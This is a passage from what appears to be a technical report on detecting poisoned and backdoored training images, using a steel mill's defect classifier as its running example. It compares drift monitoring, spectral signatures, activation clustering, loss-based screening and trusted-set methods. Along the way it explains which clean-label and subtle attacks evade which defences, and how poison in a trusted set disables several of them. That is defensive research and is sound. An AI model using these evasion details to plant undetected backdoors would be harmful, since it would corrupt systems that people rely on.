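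The mill can also hold each new picture for a fixed period before training on it. For collections such as Wikipedia, the agencies recommend freezing edits before publishing a snapshot, long enough for reviewers to check them. They acknowledge that this depends on reviewers recognising malicious edits, and that subtle ones are harder to catch.

A delay also allows time to collect enough pictures for the monitors. If camera 7 takes 200 pictures a day, split evenly among ten classes, it takes about 12 days to collect 250 pictures of inclusions, which was enough for the label test within one cluster to detect 5% false labels. Comparing image features in the "scratches" group required 3,300 pictures, which would take about five and a half months to collect. A three-week delay would therefore help against concentrated label poisoning but usually not against altered images at that rate. A longer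 delay would leave the classifier without examples of new products for months.

### Investigating one alarm

Drift tends to look different depending on its cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) points out that most definitions of drift don't specify which part of the data-generating process has changed. In Barboza's simulated data streams, drifts with different causes produced different patterns in the data and in the models' predictions. The simulations did not include attacks, but an engineer can use the same idea to look for the cause of an alarm.

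Suppose the monitor raises an alarm for the latest 1,000 pictures labelled "scratches" from camera 7. The engineer quarantines them, leaves the current model in service and investigates. The table shows which results would favour each explanation.

| Check | New lamp or lens | New steel grade | Honest labelling error | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images behind the alarm | Nearly all new pictures from one camera | New pictures from every camera | Mostly borderline cases | A small group with a shared feature or the same wrong label |
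| Labeller and date | All labellers, from one date | All labellers, while the mill rolls that grade | One labeller, or everyone after a new instruction | One account or delivery, or no clear pattern |
| Mill's logs | Maintenance at the right time | A product change at the right time | New staff or instructions | Nothing that explains the affected images |
| Second labelling | Labels mostly correct | Labellers disagree about new marks | Errors mainly in difficult pictures | Errors in clear pictures, or correct labels on altered ones |
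| Retraining without the suspect images | Worse under the new lamp | Worse on the new grade | Better on the mislabelled class | Better on the affected class, or no visible difference |

The engineer first looks for the images that caused the alarm. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones ranks the 1,000 by how new they look, and about 200 near the top lie close together in the embedding. The other 800 resemble the reference images. A new lamp is an unlikely cause because it would have changed all 1,000.

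The engineer next groups the pictures by camera, labeller and date. The other nine cameras photograph the same steel and show no change, which is evidence against a new steel grade being the cause. The mill divides the labelling at random between two people. The engineer counts how many of the pictures each person labelled "scratch" belong to the unusual group.

| Labeller | Reference window | Current window |
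|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 500 | 4 of 400 |
| B | 5 of 500 | 196 of 600 |

A change in the steel or the lighting should have affected both labellers about equally. Almost all the unusual pictures came through labeller B's account, so the cause is probably the labelling. This doesn't prove that labeller B was responsible, because somebody else could have used the account or changed the labels afterwards. The engineer would need a record of who changed the training data, what they changed and when, which AWS recommends keeping.

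A technician cleaned camera 7's lens the day before the first unusual picture, according to the maintenance log. The timing could be a coincidence. If the mill records 50 maintenance jobs and product changes a year at random times, there is a 34% chance that at least one falls within a day of any given date. A cleaner lens would also have changed labeller A's pictures. The engineer can confirm this by comparing pictures in the other nine classes from before and after the cleaning.

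Somebody from outside the labelling firm then labels a mix of 60 unusual pictures and 60 ordinary ones without seeing the original labels. Suppose this person calls 57 of the unusual pictures inclusions and agrees that 59 of the ordinary ones show scratches. The original labels on the unusual pictures are then consistently wrong. If the second labeller had agreed with those labels, the engineer would need to look for an alteration in the images instead.

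Consistent errors can still be honest mistakes. If labeller B had misunderstood an instruction, most of the inclusions B labelled in those weeks should be wrong. The engineer finds about 200 equally clear inclusions that B labelled correctly, so a misunderstanding is less likely. Deliberate relabelling is still possible, as is a software fault that saved one batch with the wrong class.

Finally, the engineer retrains the classifier with and without the 200 pictures. Two training runs on identical data can give slightly different models, so the engineer repeats each version several times. The engineer also trains a third version with 200 random pictures removed, to measure the effect of losing any 200 pictures. AWS recommends comparing new models with earlier ones on the same test set and looking for performance losses in specific areas. Here the most relevant area is inclusions in pictures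 from camera 7.

The difference may be too small to measure. With 400 verified pictures of inclusions and an accuracy of about 95%, chance alone can move the result by two percentage points either way. The training set also contains about 10,000 correctly labelled inclusions from that camera, which may outweigh 200 false labels. A clear improvement in accuracy on inclusions after removing the batch confirms that the false labels did harm, whether or not somebody planted them. If accuracy doesn't change, the batch could still contain a backdoor, since the test pictures may not include the trigger.

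On this evidence, deliberate relabelling or a software fault is more likely than a change in the steel or the camera. The mill should correct the labels before it uses the pictures, and check what else has come through labeller B's account since the first unusual picture. To tell tampering from a fault, the engineer needs to check the login records and the software's change history, and talk to labeller B.

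## How does anomaly screening find poisoned training images, and which does it miss?

Anomaly screening scores every training image and flags the most suspicious ones. It works well on backdoors that combine a visible patch with a false label, because a network that has learned such a backdoor represents the poisoned images differently from the rest of their class. Older methods miss most of the poisoned images in some clean-label attacks, where the images keep their correct labels. When poisoned images are rare, nearly all the images that any method flags are clean.

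A drift alarm applies to a whole batch, whereas screening compares each picture with the others in the same collection and gives the engineer a list of files to open. Screening doesn't need an older batch, and the three oldest families of methods don't need a trusted set either. (How much a trusted set helps is the subject of the next section.)

These screening methods need a trained network because they look for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model that has learned it. The engineer trains a classifier on the whole suspect collection, including any poison, and examines how it handles each training image. This classifier never goes into service.

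### Spectral signatures

The engineer takes all the images with one label and computes their embeddings with the newly trained network. The next step, which *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also uses for models of program code, is to average the embeddings for that label. The program subtracts this average, μ, from each embedding and finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the results vary most. An image x with embedding e(x) then gets the score

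score(x) = ((e(x) − μ) · v)²,

which is the square of its position along that direction. The program repeats this for every label and flags the highest scores.

Suppose a network's embeddings have only two numbers, and six pictures are labeled "scratches". Five show real scratches and one is poisoned. The table gives the scores for the poisoned picture when it lies far from the other five, at (6, 6), and when it lies close to them, at (3, 3).

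| Picture | Embedding | Score with poison at (6, 6) | Score with poison at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | (1, 3) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Scratch | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Scratch | (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scratch | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Scratch | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned | (6, 6) or (3, 3) | 24.5 | 0 |

With the poison at (6, 6), the average is (2.5, 2.5) and the embeddings vary most along the rising diagonal, so v = (1, 1)/√2. Subtracting the average from the poisoned picture's embedding gives (3.5, 3.5), so its score is (3.5 + 3.5)²/2 = 24.5, while no scratch scores more than 2.

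With the poison at (3, 3), the average is (2, 2). The ordinary differences between scratches are now larger than the difference the poison makes, so the embeddings vary most along the falling diagonal. The poisoned picture scores 0, the same as the most typical scratch. An engineer who removed the two highest-scoring pictures would delete two real scratches and keep the poison.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a failure of this kind. The researchers ran spectral signatures on several classes, each containing 100 poisoned images, and told the program which class to search. It flagged 135 images in each test. In most tests, none of the flagged images were poisoned, although 135 images chosen at random would have included about 15 poisoned ones. The researchers attribute this to the small separation between the embeddings of poisoned and clean images.

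The method did much better on the backdoors it was designed for. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 250 corrupted images in a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 clean images per class made the classifier misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger. Screening removed most of the corrupted images, and often all of them. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's rate.

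Those 250 images made up about 5% of a class. Poisoned images make up the same share of camera 7's scratch images but only 0.5% of the whole "scratches" class, so the mill should screen each camera separately, as with drift monitoring.

The engineer also has to decide how many images to remove. The usual rule is to remove 1.5 times the number that might be poisoned. If the mill correctly guessed 500, it would remove 750 images from each of its ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 images would be clean, even if the scores were perfect.

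### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, the method behind the thumbnail mosaics described earlier, splits the embeddings of one class into two clusters. It places two centres among the embeddings, then repeatedly assigns each image to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its images' embeddings, until the assignments stop changing. Poisoned images that lie far from the rest end up in a small cluster of their own. The engineer then inspects whichever cluster is smaller or looks less like the class.

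The program always produces two clusters, even if every image is clean. The procedure also favours clusters of similar size, because it tries to make the average squared distance to the nearest centre as small as possible. Giving a separate cluster to a poisoned share ε at distance d from the clean images reduces this average by

ε(1 − ε)d².

If the clean images follow a bell curve with standard deviation S along their widest direction, splitting them in half reduces the average by about 0.64S². The poison therefore gets its own cluster only if d is large enough that separating it reduces the average by more than this. That requires d to exceed about 3.7S when 5% of the images are poisoned, as among camera 7's scratches, and about 11S when 0.5% are, as in the whole "scratches" class. Otherwise the engineer sees two large clusters of ordinary steel, with the poison in one of them.

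Spectral signatures depend on the same quantity, because ε(1 − ε)d² is also the variance that the poison adds along its own direction.

### Low loss as a warning sign

A training image's loss measures how far the classifier's answer is from the recorded label. A trigger that always appears with the same label is a much simpler pattern than real scratches, which vary in length, depth and angle. Networks therefore tend to learn poisoned images early, which makes an unusually low loss suspicious.

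An early method of this kind, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), sets aside a fixed share of the images with the lowest loss. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, object that some clean images have an equally low loss by the end of training, so no fixed threshold can separate them from the poison. Their own method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model that is good at the backdoor and poor at everything else. It uses the loss

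C × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and C is a constant. The procedure has four stages:

1. Train a model on the whole collection and take the half of the images with the lowest loss.
2. Train a new model on that half while training it to get the other half wrong. Split the whole collection again at a loss of C/2, which corresponds to p = 1/2. Take the lower half of the suspicious images for another round, and continue until the split is stable.
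3. Use the model from the first round to recover clean images from the suspicious part. Most of these belong to the class that the backdoor targets.
4. Train the final classifier on the images that remain outside the suspicious part.

On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two networks, HARVEY found between 98.5% and 100% of the poisoned images in six attacks. Between a quarter and nearly half of the images it rejected were clean, but the final classifiers were almost as accurate as those trained without a defence. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

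The researchers poisoned 10% of the collection in five of the six attacks, and half of the target class in the clean-label attack. These conditions strongly favour a method that starts by looking for a simple and common pattern.

### The three families on the same data

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, compared their method with 12 others on CIFAR-10. They made sure each backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time. They don't give the poison rate for this comparison, although several of their other experiments used 0.3%. The table shows results for five of their ten attacks, with equal numbers of images in every class. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

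| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ABL | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch, false label | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 86.4% / 3.9% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| Blend: faint overlay, false label | 91.8% / 4.9% | 96.4% / 5.7% | 90.2% / 10.3% | 98.8% / 6.1% |
| WaNet: slight warping, false label | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 78.6% / 8.2% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| Sleeper Agent: clean-label | 61.3% / 5.1% | 45.6% / 17.9% | 20.3% / 1.7% | 95.0% / 16.2% |
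| Narcissus: clean-label | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 1.8% / 2.8% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

Spectral signatures found nearly all of the BadNets poison and very little of the Narcissus poison. A BadNets image shows something from another class under a false label, and only the patch connects it to that label. Its embedding therefore probably lies apart from those of the class's real members, like the picture at (6, 6). A Narcissus image belongs to its labeled class and has the usual features of that class as well as the alteration, so its embedding probably lies among those of the clean images, like the picture at (3, 3).

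Abbasi and colleagues also consider spectral and activation filters effective against many patches and false labels, but they warn that older dataset-cleaning methods struggle with triggers that differ from image to image.

Another method in the comparison, ASSET, did detect clean-label poison. It found 92.1% of the Narcissus poison, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. These results also come from researchers proposing a competing method. They ran each older method with its recommended settings, which may not have been the best for this data.

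RPP stands for randomized probability perturbation. It adds random noise to an image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three changes:

score(x) = ⅓ Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + noiseⱼ)|.

Here pₖ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. A learned trigger tends to keep the prediction stable despite the noise, so a low score is suspicious. The threshold is set using about 100 verified clean images, so that roughly 5% of them would fall below it.

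For clean images from the same distribution as the verified ones, the expected false-positive rate is at most about 6%. In a separate test on images kept out of training, the rate stayed within that limit. The rates for the two clean-label attacks may be much higher because the classifier had trained on the images it was screening but not on the verified ones, and networks are often more stable on images they were trained on.

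### Unequal classes

Defect collections rarely have classes of equal size. Lin and colleagues made one class of CIFAR-10 larger than the other nine, then relabelled images from the smaller classes as the large one. The table shows the detection rates for BadNets.

| Size of the largest class relative to the others | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ABL | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93.1% | 97.8% | 86.4% | 98.5% |
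| 2 times | 55.6% | 56.1% | 23.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 times | 35.2% | 50.8% | 0% | 96.7% |
| 100 times | 29.7% | 39.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Lin and colleagues explain that the largest class dominates the statistics the older methods rely on, while small classes supply too few images for a reliable estimate. The share of poisoned images within the class probably matters too. If the poison rate was 0.3% throughout, the balanced set had 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the class that received them. The most unequal set had only about 5,200 images, so it would have had about 16 poisoned ones, or 0.3% of the large class. Those 16 would have been harder to detect with the older methods even if the small classes had no effect.

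RPP, which scores each image separately, performed better when class sizes were unequal, but it missed much of the less conspicuous poison. With one class 200 times the size of the others, it found 56.7% of the Narcissus images, while ASSET, which had done very well on equal classes, found 2%. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes naturally vary in size, RPP detected 75% to 87% of the poison in six attacks and flagged 11% to 24% of the clean images.

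At a real mill, sound steel would be the largest class, so defects falsely labeled as sound would be the most diluted as well as the most dangerous. A mill can reduce the dilution by screening the images labeled as sound separately for each camera and month.

### What the rates mean for a million images

The share of flagged images that are poisoned depends on the poison rate ε, the detection rate T and the false-positive rate F:

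share = εT / (εT + (1 − ε)F).

The next table applies the rates from the balanced comparison to the mill's million pictures, 500 of them poisoned.

| Method and poison | Poisoned pictures found | All flagged pictures | Flagged pictures that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, BadNets | 489 | 28,500 | 1 in 58 |
| Spectral signatures, BadNets | 466 | 56,400 | 1 in 121 |
| RPP, BadNets | 492 | 59,500 | 1 in 121 |
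| RPP, Narcissus | 480 | 196,400 | 1 in 409 |
| Spectral signatures, Narcissus | 60 | 85,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Activation clustering, Narcissus | 46 | 266,900 | 1 in 5,700 |

In the Narcissus attack, an unscreened picture has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being poisoned. A picture flagged by spectral signatures is barely more likely to be poisoned, and one flagged by activation clustering is less likely, because activation clustering flags a larger share of clean pictures than of poisoned ones.

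Checking the 56,400 pictures in the second row would take 940 hours at one minute each. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5.6% to about 0.05%, with the detection rate unchanged, for half of the flagged pictures to be poisoned.

The flags are more useful if the engineer counts them by camera and class. At the BadNets rates for spectral signatures, an ordinary group of 10,000 pictures would have about 560 flags, give or take 23, while the poisoned group would have about 1,000, nearly half of them correct. At the Narcissus rates, an ordinary group would have about 850 flags and the poisoned group about 870, a difference too small to notice.

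As with human inspectors, this comparison assumes that false alarms are equally common in every group. It also requires one threshold for all the groups, because flagging the top 750 pictures in each group would give every group the same count.

Scores from benchmarks with a lot of poison don't carry over to a collection with very little. In one CIFAR-10 test with BadNets, HARVEY found all the poisoned images, and 55.7% of the images it rejected were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, that works out to a false-positive rate of 8.8%. At the mill, the same detection and false-positive rates would flag about 88,900 images, of which only 1 in 178 would be poisoned.

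Even that assumes the detection rate stays the same, which is unlikely, because the variance that the poison adds falls to about a tenth when the poisoned share of a class falls from 5% to 0.5%. HARVEY's first step keeps half of the collection, so at the mill it would leave at most 500 poisoned pictures among 500,000, and its next model would still train almost entirely on clean pictures.

### Screening without a trained classifier

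A mill may want to check pictures at intake, before it has labels or a newly trained model. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for planted patches using only the images. It relies on an autoencoder, which tends to rebuild a patch badly if the patch is unlike anything in its training data.

The program calculates the reconstruction error for each pixel and averages it over small square patches, 25 pixels wide in an image 320 pixels wide. It then compares the highest patch average in each image with the patch averages from a set of clean images, and flags the image if its highest average is far enough into the upper tail of the clean ones.

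Liezenga and colleagues trained the autoencoder on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Training it on their own pictures of military vehicles didn't improve detection. They still needed clean pictures from the same source to learn which errors were normal, but 99 were enough for the vehicle pictures. A mill could probably verify that many in a day.

The AUROC, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, was between 0.94 and 0.97 on three collections. Half of the test pictures contained a patch. Patches 10 pixels wide were almost impossible to detect, even with slices of the same width. Liezenga and colleagues don't expect the method to work on poisoning without patches. It also cannot detect false labels because it doesn't use labels.

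They also tried four anomaly detectors built for industrial inspection. On MS COCO, three did no better than guessing and the fourth did poorly. They suggest that these detectors need pictures that closely resemble one another, such as photographs of a single product. Pictures of steel strip are much more uniform than MS COCO's street scenes and kitchens, so the detectors could do better at a mill. However, the detectors would also raise many false alarms there, because they are designed to find scratches and pits.

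### Rare defects among the flagged pictures

A screening program measures how unusual a picture is, and genuine defects can be very unusual. Suppose a damaged roller leaves a new kind of curved scratch, and the mill has 40 pictures of it among 10,000 of ordinary scratches. Spectral signatures may give all 40 a high score, and activation clustering may put them in a small cluster of their own, much as these methods would with poisoned pictures.

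If a script deleted everything the program flagged, the next classifier would never learn to recognize the new scratch. Overall accuracy would hardly change, since the test set would contain very few such scratches, and the mill might only find out about the problem from a customer. Automatic deletion is therefore far riskier than you would expect from losing 5% of a large collection.

Loss-based screening makes nearly the opposite mistake, flagging clean images that are easy to learn, often from the class that the backdoor targets. It usually doesn't flag rare defects, because they are hard to learn and have a high loss. Deleting too many easy images also harms the classifier. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried a version of HARVEY with the ordinary training loss, it removed many more clean images, and the final classifier's accuracy in the WaNet test fell from 93.6% to 84.1%.

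A safer policy is to quarantine flagged images and have a reviewer sort them in groups, since judging 40 similar scratches together takes much less time than judging them one by one. This should work well for false labels, but not for alterations too faint for the reviewer to see.

### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that these mistakes have a cause that better scoring cannot remove. Screening usually treats poisoned images as outliers, but a backdoor is a feature that predicts a label, as is every natural feature a classifier uses. They show that without some assumption about the structure of clean data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature.

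Suppose 500 of the mill's pictures of scratches contain a bright streak. Someone may have added the streak to plant a backdoor, or a loose lamp may have caused it whenever the strip vibrated enough to be scratched. If the files are identical in both cases, any program that examines only the files must give the same answer for both, and one of those answers will be wrong.

*EX-RAY* (2021) described how natural features cause false alarms in programs that search trained models for backdoors. In one round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition, contestants' programs raised many false alarms because up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural features that were hard to distinguish from planted triggers. The eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, could act as a trigger for the junco class.

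Khaddaj and colleagues examine the assumptions, many of them unstated, behind existing defences and propose one of their own, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength formally and derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees if the assumption holds. They also report that the method works in practice.

The assumption is reasonable for a trigger that overrides everything else in a picture. It is less convincing for a mill, where one lamp or camera could easily affect 10,000 pictures more strongly than an attacker affects 500. In the backdoors that Xu and colleagues tested, the trigger is a natural feature and only the labels are wrong.

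Later work has done more to change the assumption than to answer the argument. Zhao and Wressnegger assume that poison is easier to learn than clean data, while Lin and colleagues assume that a trigger keeps a classifier's prediction stable under noise. In 2024, Pichler and colleagues proved a related limit for detectors that have no description of the poison.

These arguments all concern what a program can learn from the images and labels alone. The mill also has maintenance logs, delivery records and nine other cameras, and a loose lamp would probably show up in at least one of them.

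## How much does a small set of verified images help?

A small set of images verified as clean, called a trusted set, can make poison much easier to find. In recent tests, 22 to 300 verified images were enough to find nearly all the poison in many versions of a 50,000-image collection. But the trusted set must cover every class, and a single poisoned image in it can cause some checks to fail.

Without a trusted set, a screening program has to estimate what normal images look like from data that already contains the poison. In the earlier example with six embeddings, the poisoned picture at (3, 3) pulled the average to (2, 2) and got the lowest possible suspicion score. The average of the five real scratches is (1.8, 1.8). The poisoned picture is 1.70 from that point and every scratch is within 1.44, so the poisoned picture becomes the most suspicious of the six. The margin is small, and it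 would disappear if the network represented the poisoned picture exactly like a scratch.

### What happens when the trusted set contains poison

Zeng and colleagues put poisoned images into the trusted sets of five published defences. The frequency detector checks single images for unusual fine and coarse patterns of brightness. MNTD estimates whether a finished model contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are meant to remove a backdoor from a model, and MW-Net is meant to train a good model despite false labels.

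| Defence and measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% (1 poisoned in 100) | 50% |
| MNTD: AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% (10 in 1,000) | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: backdoor success afterwards | 18.83% | 62.67% (30 in 1,000) | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: backdoor success afterwards | 12.58% | 81.82% (8 in 1,000) | 97.4% |
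| MW-Net: accuracy on clean images | 91.18% | 81.84% (20 in 100) | 69.99% |

The AUC here is the share of pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, in which the backdoored model has the higher suspicion score. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. MNTD ranks almost every pair correctly at an AUC of 99.92%, but gets more than a third wrong at 62.78%. It learns to tell the two kinds of model apart by training hundreds of clean and backdoored models on the trusted set, so poison in that set probably gets into the models meant as clean examples.

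How clean the trusted set must be depends on the defence. Zeng and colleagues write that less than 1% of poison in the set makes these defences much worse, but in their table this is true only of I-BAU. MW-Net still improved accuracy by 12 percentage points with a fifth of its trusted labels false. A mill should therefore test its chosen method with a few deliberately spoiled references before relying on it.

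Poison could easily get into a trusted set that the mill draws from its own collection. If an engineer takes 30 random pictures from each of the 100 camera-and-class groups, there is a 79% chance that the 30 from the affected group include at least one poisoned picture. If an inspector as good as the 48 labelling experts then replaces every picture that looks wrong, that chance falls to 13% when only the labels are false, but to 77% when only the images have changed.

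### Extracting a clean subset from a poisoned collection

Meta-Sift, the program that Zeng and colleagues built, selects images that are probably clean without needing any verified ones. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. The program therefore looks for a split of the collection into B and the rest that maximises

Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over the images z outside B,

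where θ(B) is the model trained on B and L is its loss on an image. B must contain at least half of the images, so the method assumes that poison is in the minority.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Train a classifier on all the images for one pass.
2. In a second pass, make a trial update to the classifier with each batch of images. A small second network then learns to give lower weights to images with a high loss, and the classifier trains on the reweighted batch.
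3. Repeat the first two steps with different random starts.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, have each trained pair of networks weigh the results, and average the weights.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 unpoisoned images under each of the 12 attacks Zeng and colleagues tried. The selection took about 500 seconds, compared with 5,411 for training an ordinary classifier. With Meta-Sift's selection as its trusted set, I-BAU reduced a backdoor's success rate on traffic signs from 97.43% to 10.65%, slightly lower than with randomly chosen clean images.

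Simpler ways of picking typical images can fail badly. One method reconstructed a typical image of each class from the trained model and chose the training images closest to that reconstruction. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 images the method chose for the affected class were poisoned.

Meta-Sift becomes less reliable as it selects more images. On a set of about 39,000 traffic signs, the first 4,000 or so images it chose were clean when the poisoning changed only labels, but in the Narcissus attack precision started to fall after about 2,000. Selections of this size are enough for most defences but too small to train a good classifier. Zeng and colleagues also tested two kinds of poison altered by an attacker who fully knew the method, and neither appeared in the top 1,000 images. They leave open whether a better attempt could succeed.

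A mill could use Meta-Sift to choose candidates for its trusted set, but it would still have to verify them. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the method tends to select unusually consistent images. If so, it would probably leave out images of rare scratches, and a later check that used the selection as its standard might flag such images as poisoned.

### Comparing suspects with clean images

ASSET, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues compared with RPP, trains a network to have a low loss on the trusted images and a high loss on the suspect collection. For clean images in the collection, these two goals largely cancel out because the trusted set contains similar images. It contains nothing similar to the poisoned images, so their loss rises and ASSET flags them. If the trusted set did contain similar poisoned images, training on it would keep their loss down too.

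Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, start from a classifier trained on the suspect collection and compare each image's embedding with those of verified images from the same class. Their method, SCR, finds the mixture of verified embeddings that comes closest to the suspect's embedding. The weights in the mixture cannot be negative and must add up to 1. What remains after subtracting the mixture is the residual:

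residual = embedding − closest mixture of clean embeddings.

Suppose the trusted set has two images of scratches, with embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2). A new scratch at (1, 1) is halfway between them, so its residual, the part that a mixture of the clean images cannot explain, is (0, 0). Two poisoned images lie at (2, 2) and (2.5, 1.5). Their closest mixtures are (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), so both poisoned images have a residual of (1, 1) even though they show different scratches.

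A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, since 30 references will not cover every kind of scratch. SCR therefore tests for a shift that many images in a class share. It models the class's residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift. It selects a class only if the shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes. Within a selected class, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift.

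The verified images also set the threshold for the scores. SCR calculates each verified image's residual from the others in its class, so that no image lowers its own residual. With 30 verified images per class, the default threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average score.

The table shows the average rates. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

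| Collection | Verified images | Attacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 12 | 99.71% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 9 | 99.87% | 0.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 9 | 99.81% | 0.23% |

SCR's lowest detection rate in any single test was 98.2%. On the three collections without poison, it selected no class and flagged no images. After the models were retrained without the flagged images, the backdoors succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Detection was worse with very few verified images and improved little beyond about 30 per class.

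The overall false-positive rates understate the share of clean images flagged in the attacked class. In one CIFAR-10 test with correctly labelled poison, SCR had an overall false-positive rate of 2.44%, or about 1,200 of the 49,500 clean images. Because SCR selected only the attacked class, all of these false positives were among that class's 4,500 clean images, a rate of 27%.

SCR could still be useful at the mill. If it selected only camera 7's scratches and had the same rates there, it would flag all 500 poisoned pictures and about 2,550 clean ones. One in six flagged pictures would be poisoned, compared with one in 121 for spectral signatures in the easier BadNets case.

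However, SCR might not select the right group. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, poison made up at least about 9% of the attacked class, compared with 5% of the mill's group and 0.5% of all its scratches. They also assumed that an attack targets only one class and left attacks on several classes to future work. Selecting the class is essential, because the false-positive rate rose to 47–63% when they skipped that step.

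### Using confirmed poison as well

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) also uses images confirmed to be poisoned. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. That is too few to train a classifier, so the method compares each suspect image directly with all 22.

SAGE gets its embeddings from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has never seen the suspect collection. During training, the network had to predict each image's class from the classes of the most similar images in a small reference batch. This taught it to place similar images close together. The suspicion score for image i is

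score(i) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ),

where j runs over the verified images, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two embeddings. The constant τ, which the network learns during training, sets how much more the closest images count. SAGE removes image i if the score is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean images. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned images is 0.7, its score is 0.57 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.6, the score is 0.27 and the image stays. For SAGE to remove it, the suspect must be about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones. That figure is uncertain because Han and colleagues give τ as 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another for what seems to be the same network. If τ is 3.5, the difference would have to be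 0.65.

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on three triggerless clean-label attacks, which make a model misclassify one chosen picture. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. Its false-positive rate was 0.6% to 1.0%. The most effective attack succeeded in at least 95% of trials without a defence and never succeeded after cleaning. If these rates held for the mill's collection, between one in 22 and one in 12 of the pictures SAGE flagged would be poisoned.

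In one of the three attacks, classifiers trained from scratch after cleaning were about five percentage points less accurate than those trained without a defence. The removal of images is probably not the main reason, because accuracy fell by about as much with a competing method that removed only about 200. The training procedure may have differed.

SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It reduced the success of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but a backdoor that blends a faint pattern into the image still succeeded 46% of the time, down from 94%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images in an attack without a trigger. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but there were only 20 trials, so this was a drop from six successes to two.

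Covering every class mattered more than having many verified images. With clean examples from every class, SAGE needed two confirmed poisoned images to find most of the poison, and it removed about 200 clean images. With randomly chosen clean examples, it needed about five confirmed poisoned images and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean ones. The exact benefit is unclear because other counts Han and colleagues report for the same attacks imply about 350 to 500 clean removals with balanced examples. Either way, a mill should verify some images from every class before verifying more from the common ones.

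Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned, but the formula gives some idea. If one of the 20 looks just like the two confirmed poisoned images, and τ is 13, a poisoned suspect would need a similarity advantage of 0.23 instead of 0.18. If two of the 20 do, the score could never reach 0.5, so SAGE would miss all poison of that kind.

Every SAGE score would be zero until the mill had confirmed its first poisoned images, so SAGE is better suited to the investigation after a first find. It detects poison by its resemblance to the confirmed examples, so it might miss a second attack that looks quite different. Han and colleagues warn that their network may work less well on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as medical scans. Images of steel surfaces could pose the same problem.

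### A test with a mathematical guarantee

Esfandiari and colleagues compare a model based on clean data with one based on suspect data. Their proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Pictures of steel drawn one by one from a shuffled box are exchangeable, even though each draw changes what is left in the box. Pictures taken in sequence as a lamp ages are not, because the later ones tend to be darker.

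For each possible label of a new picture, the test calculates a p-value, which is the share of pictures in the dataset that fit their own labels no better than the new picture fits the label being tested. The test keeps every label with a p-value above a threshold ε. If the new picture and the dataset are exchangeable, the labels it keeps include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε.

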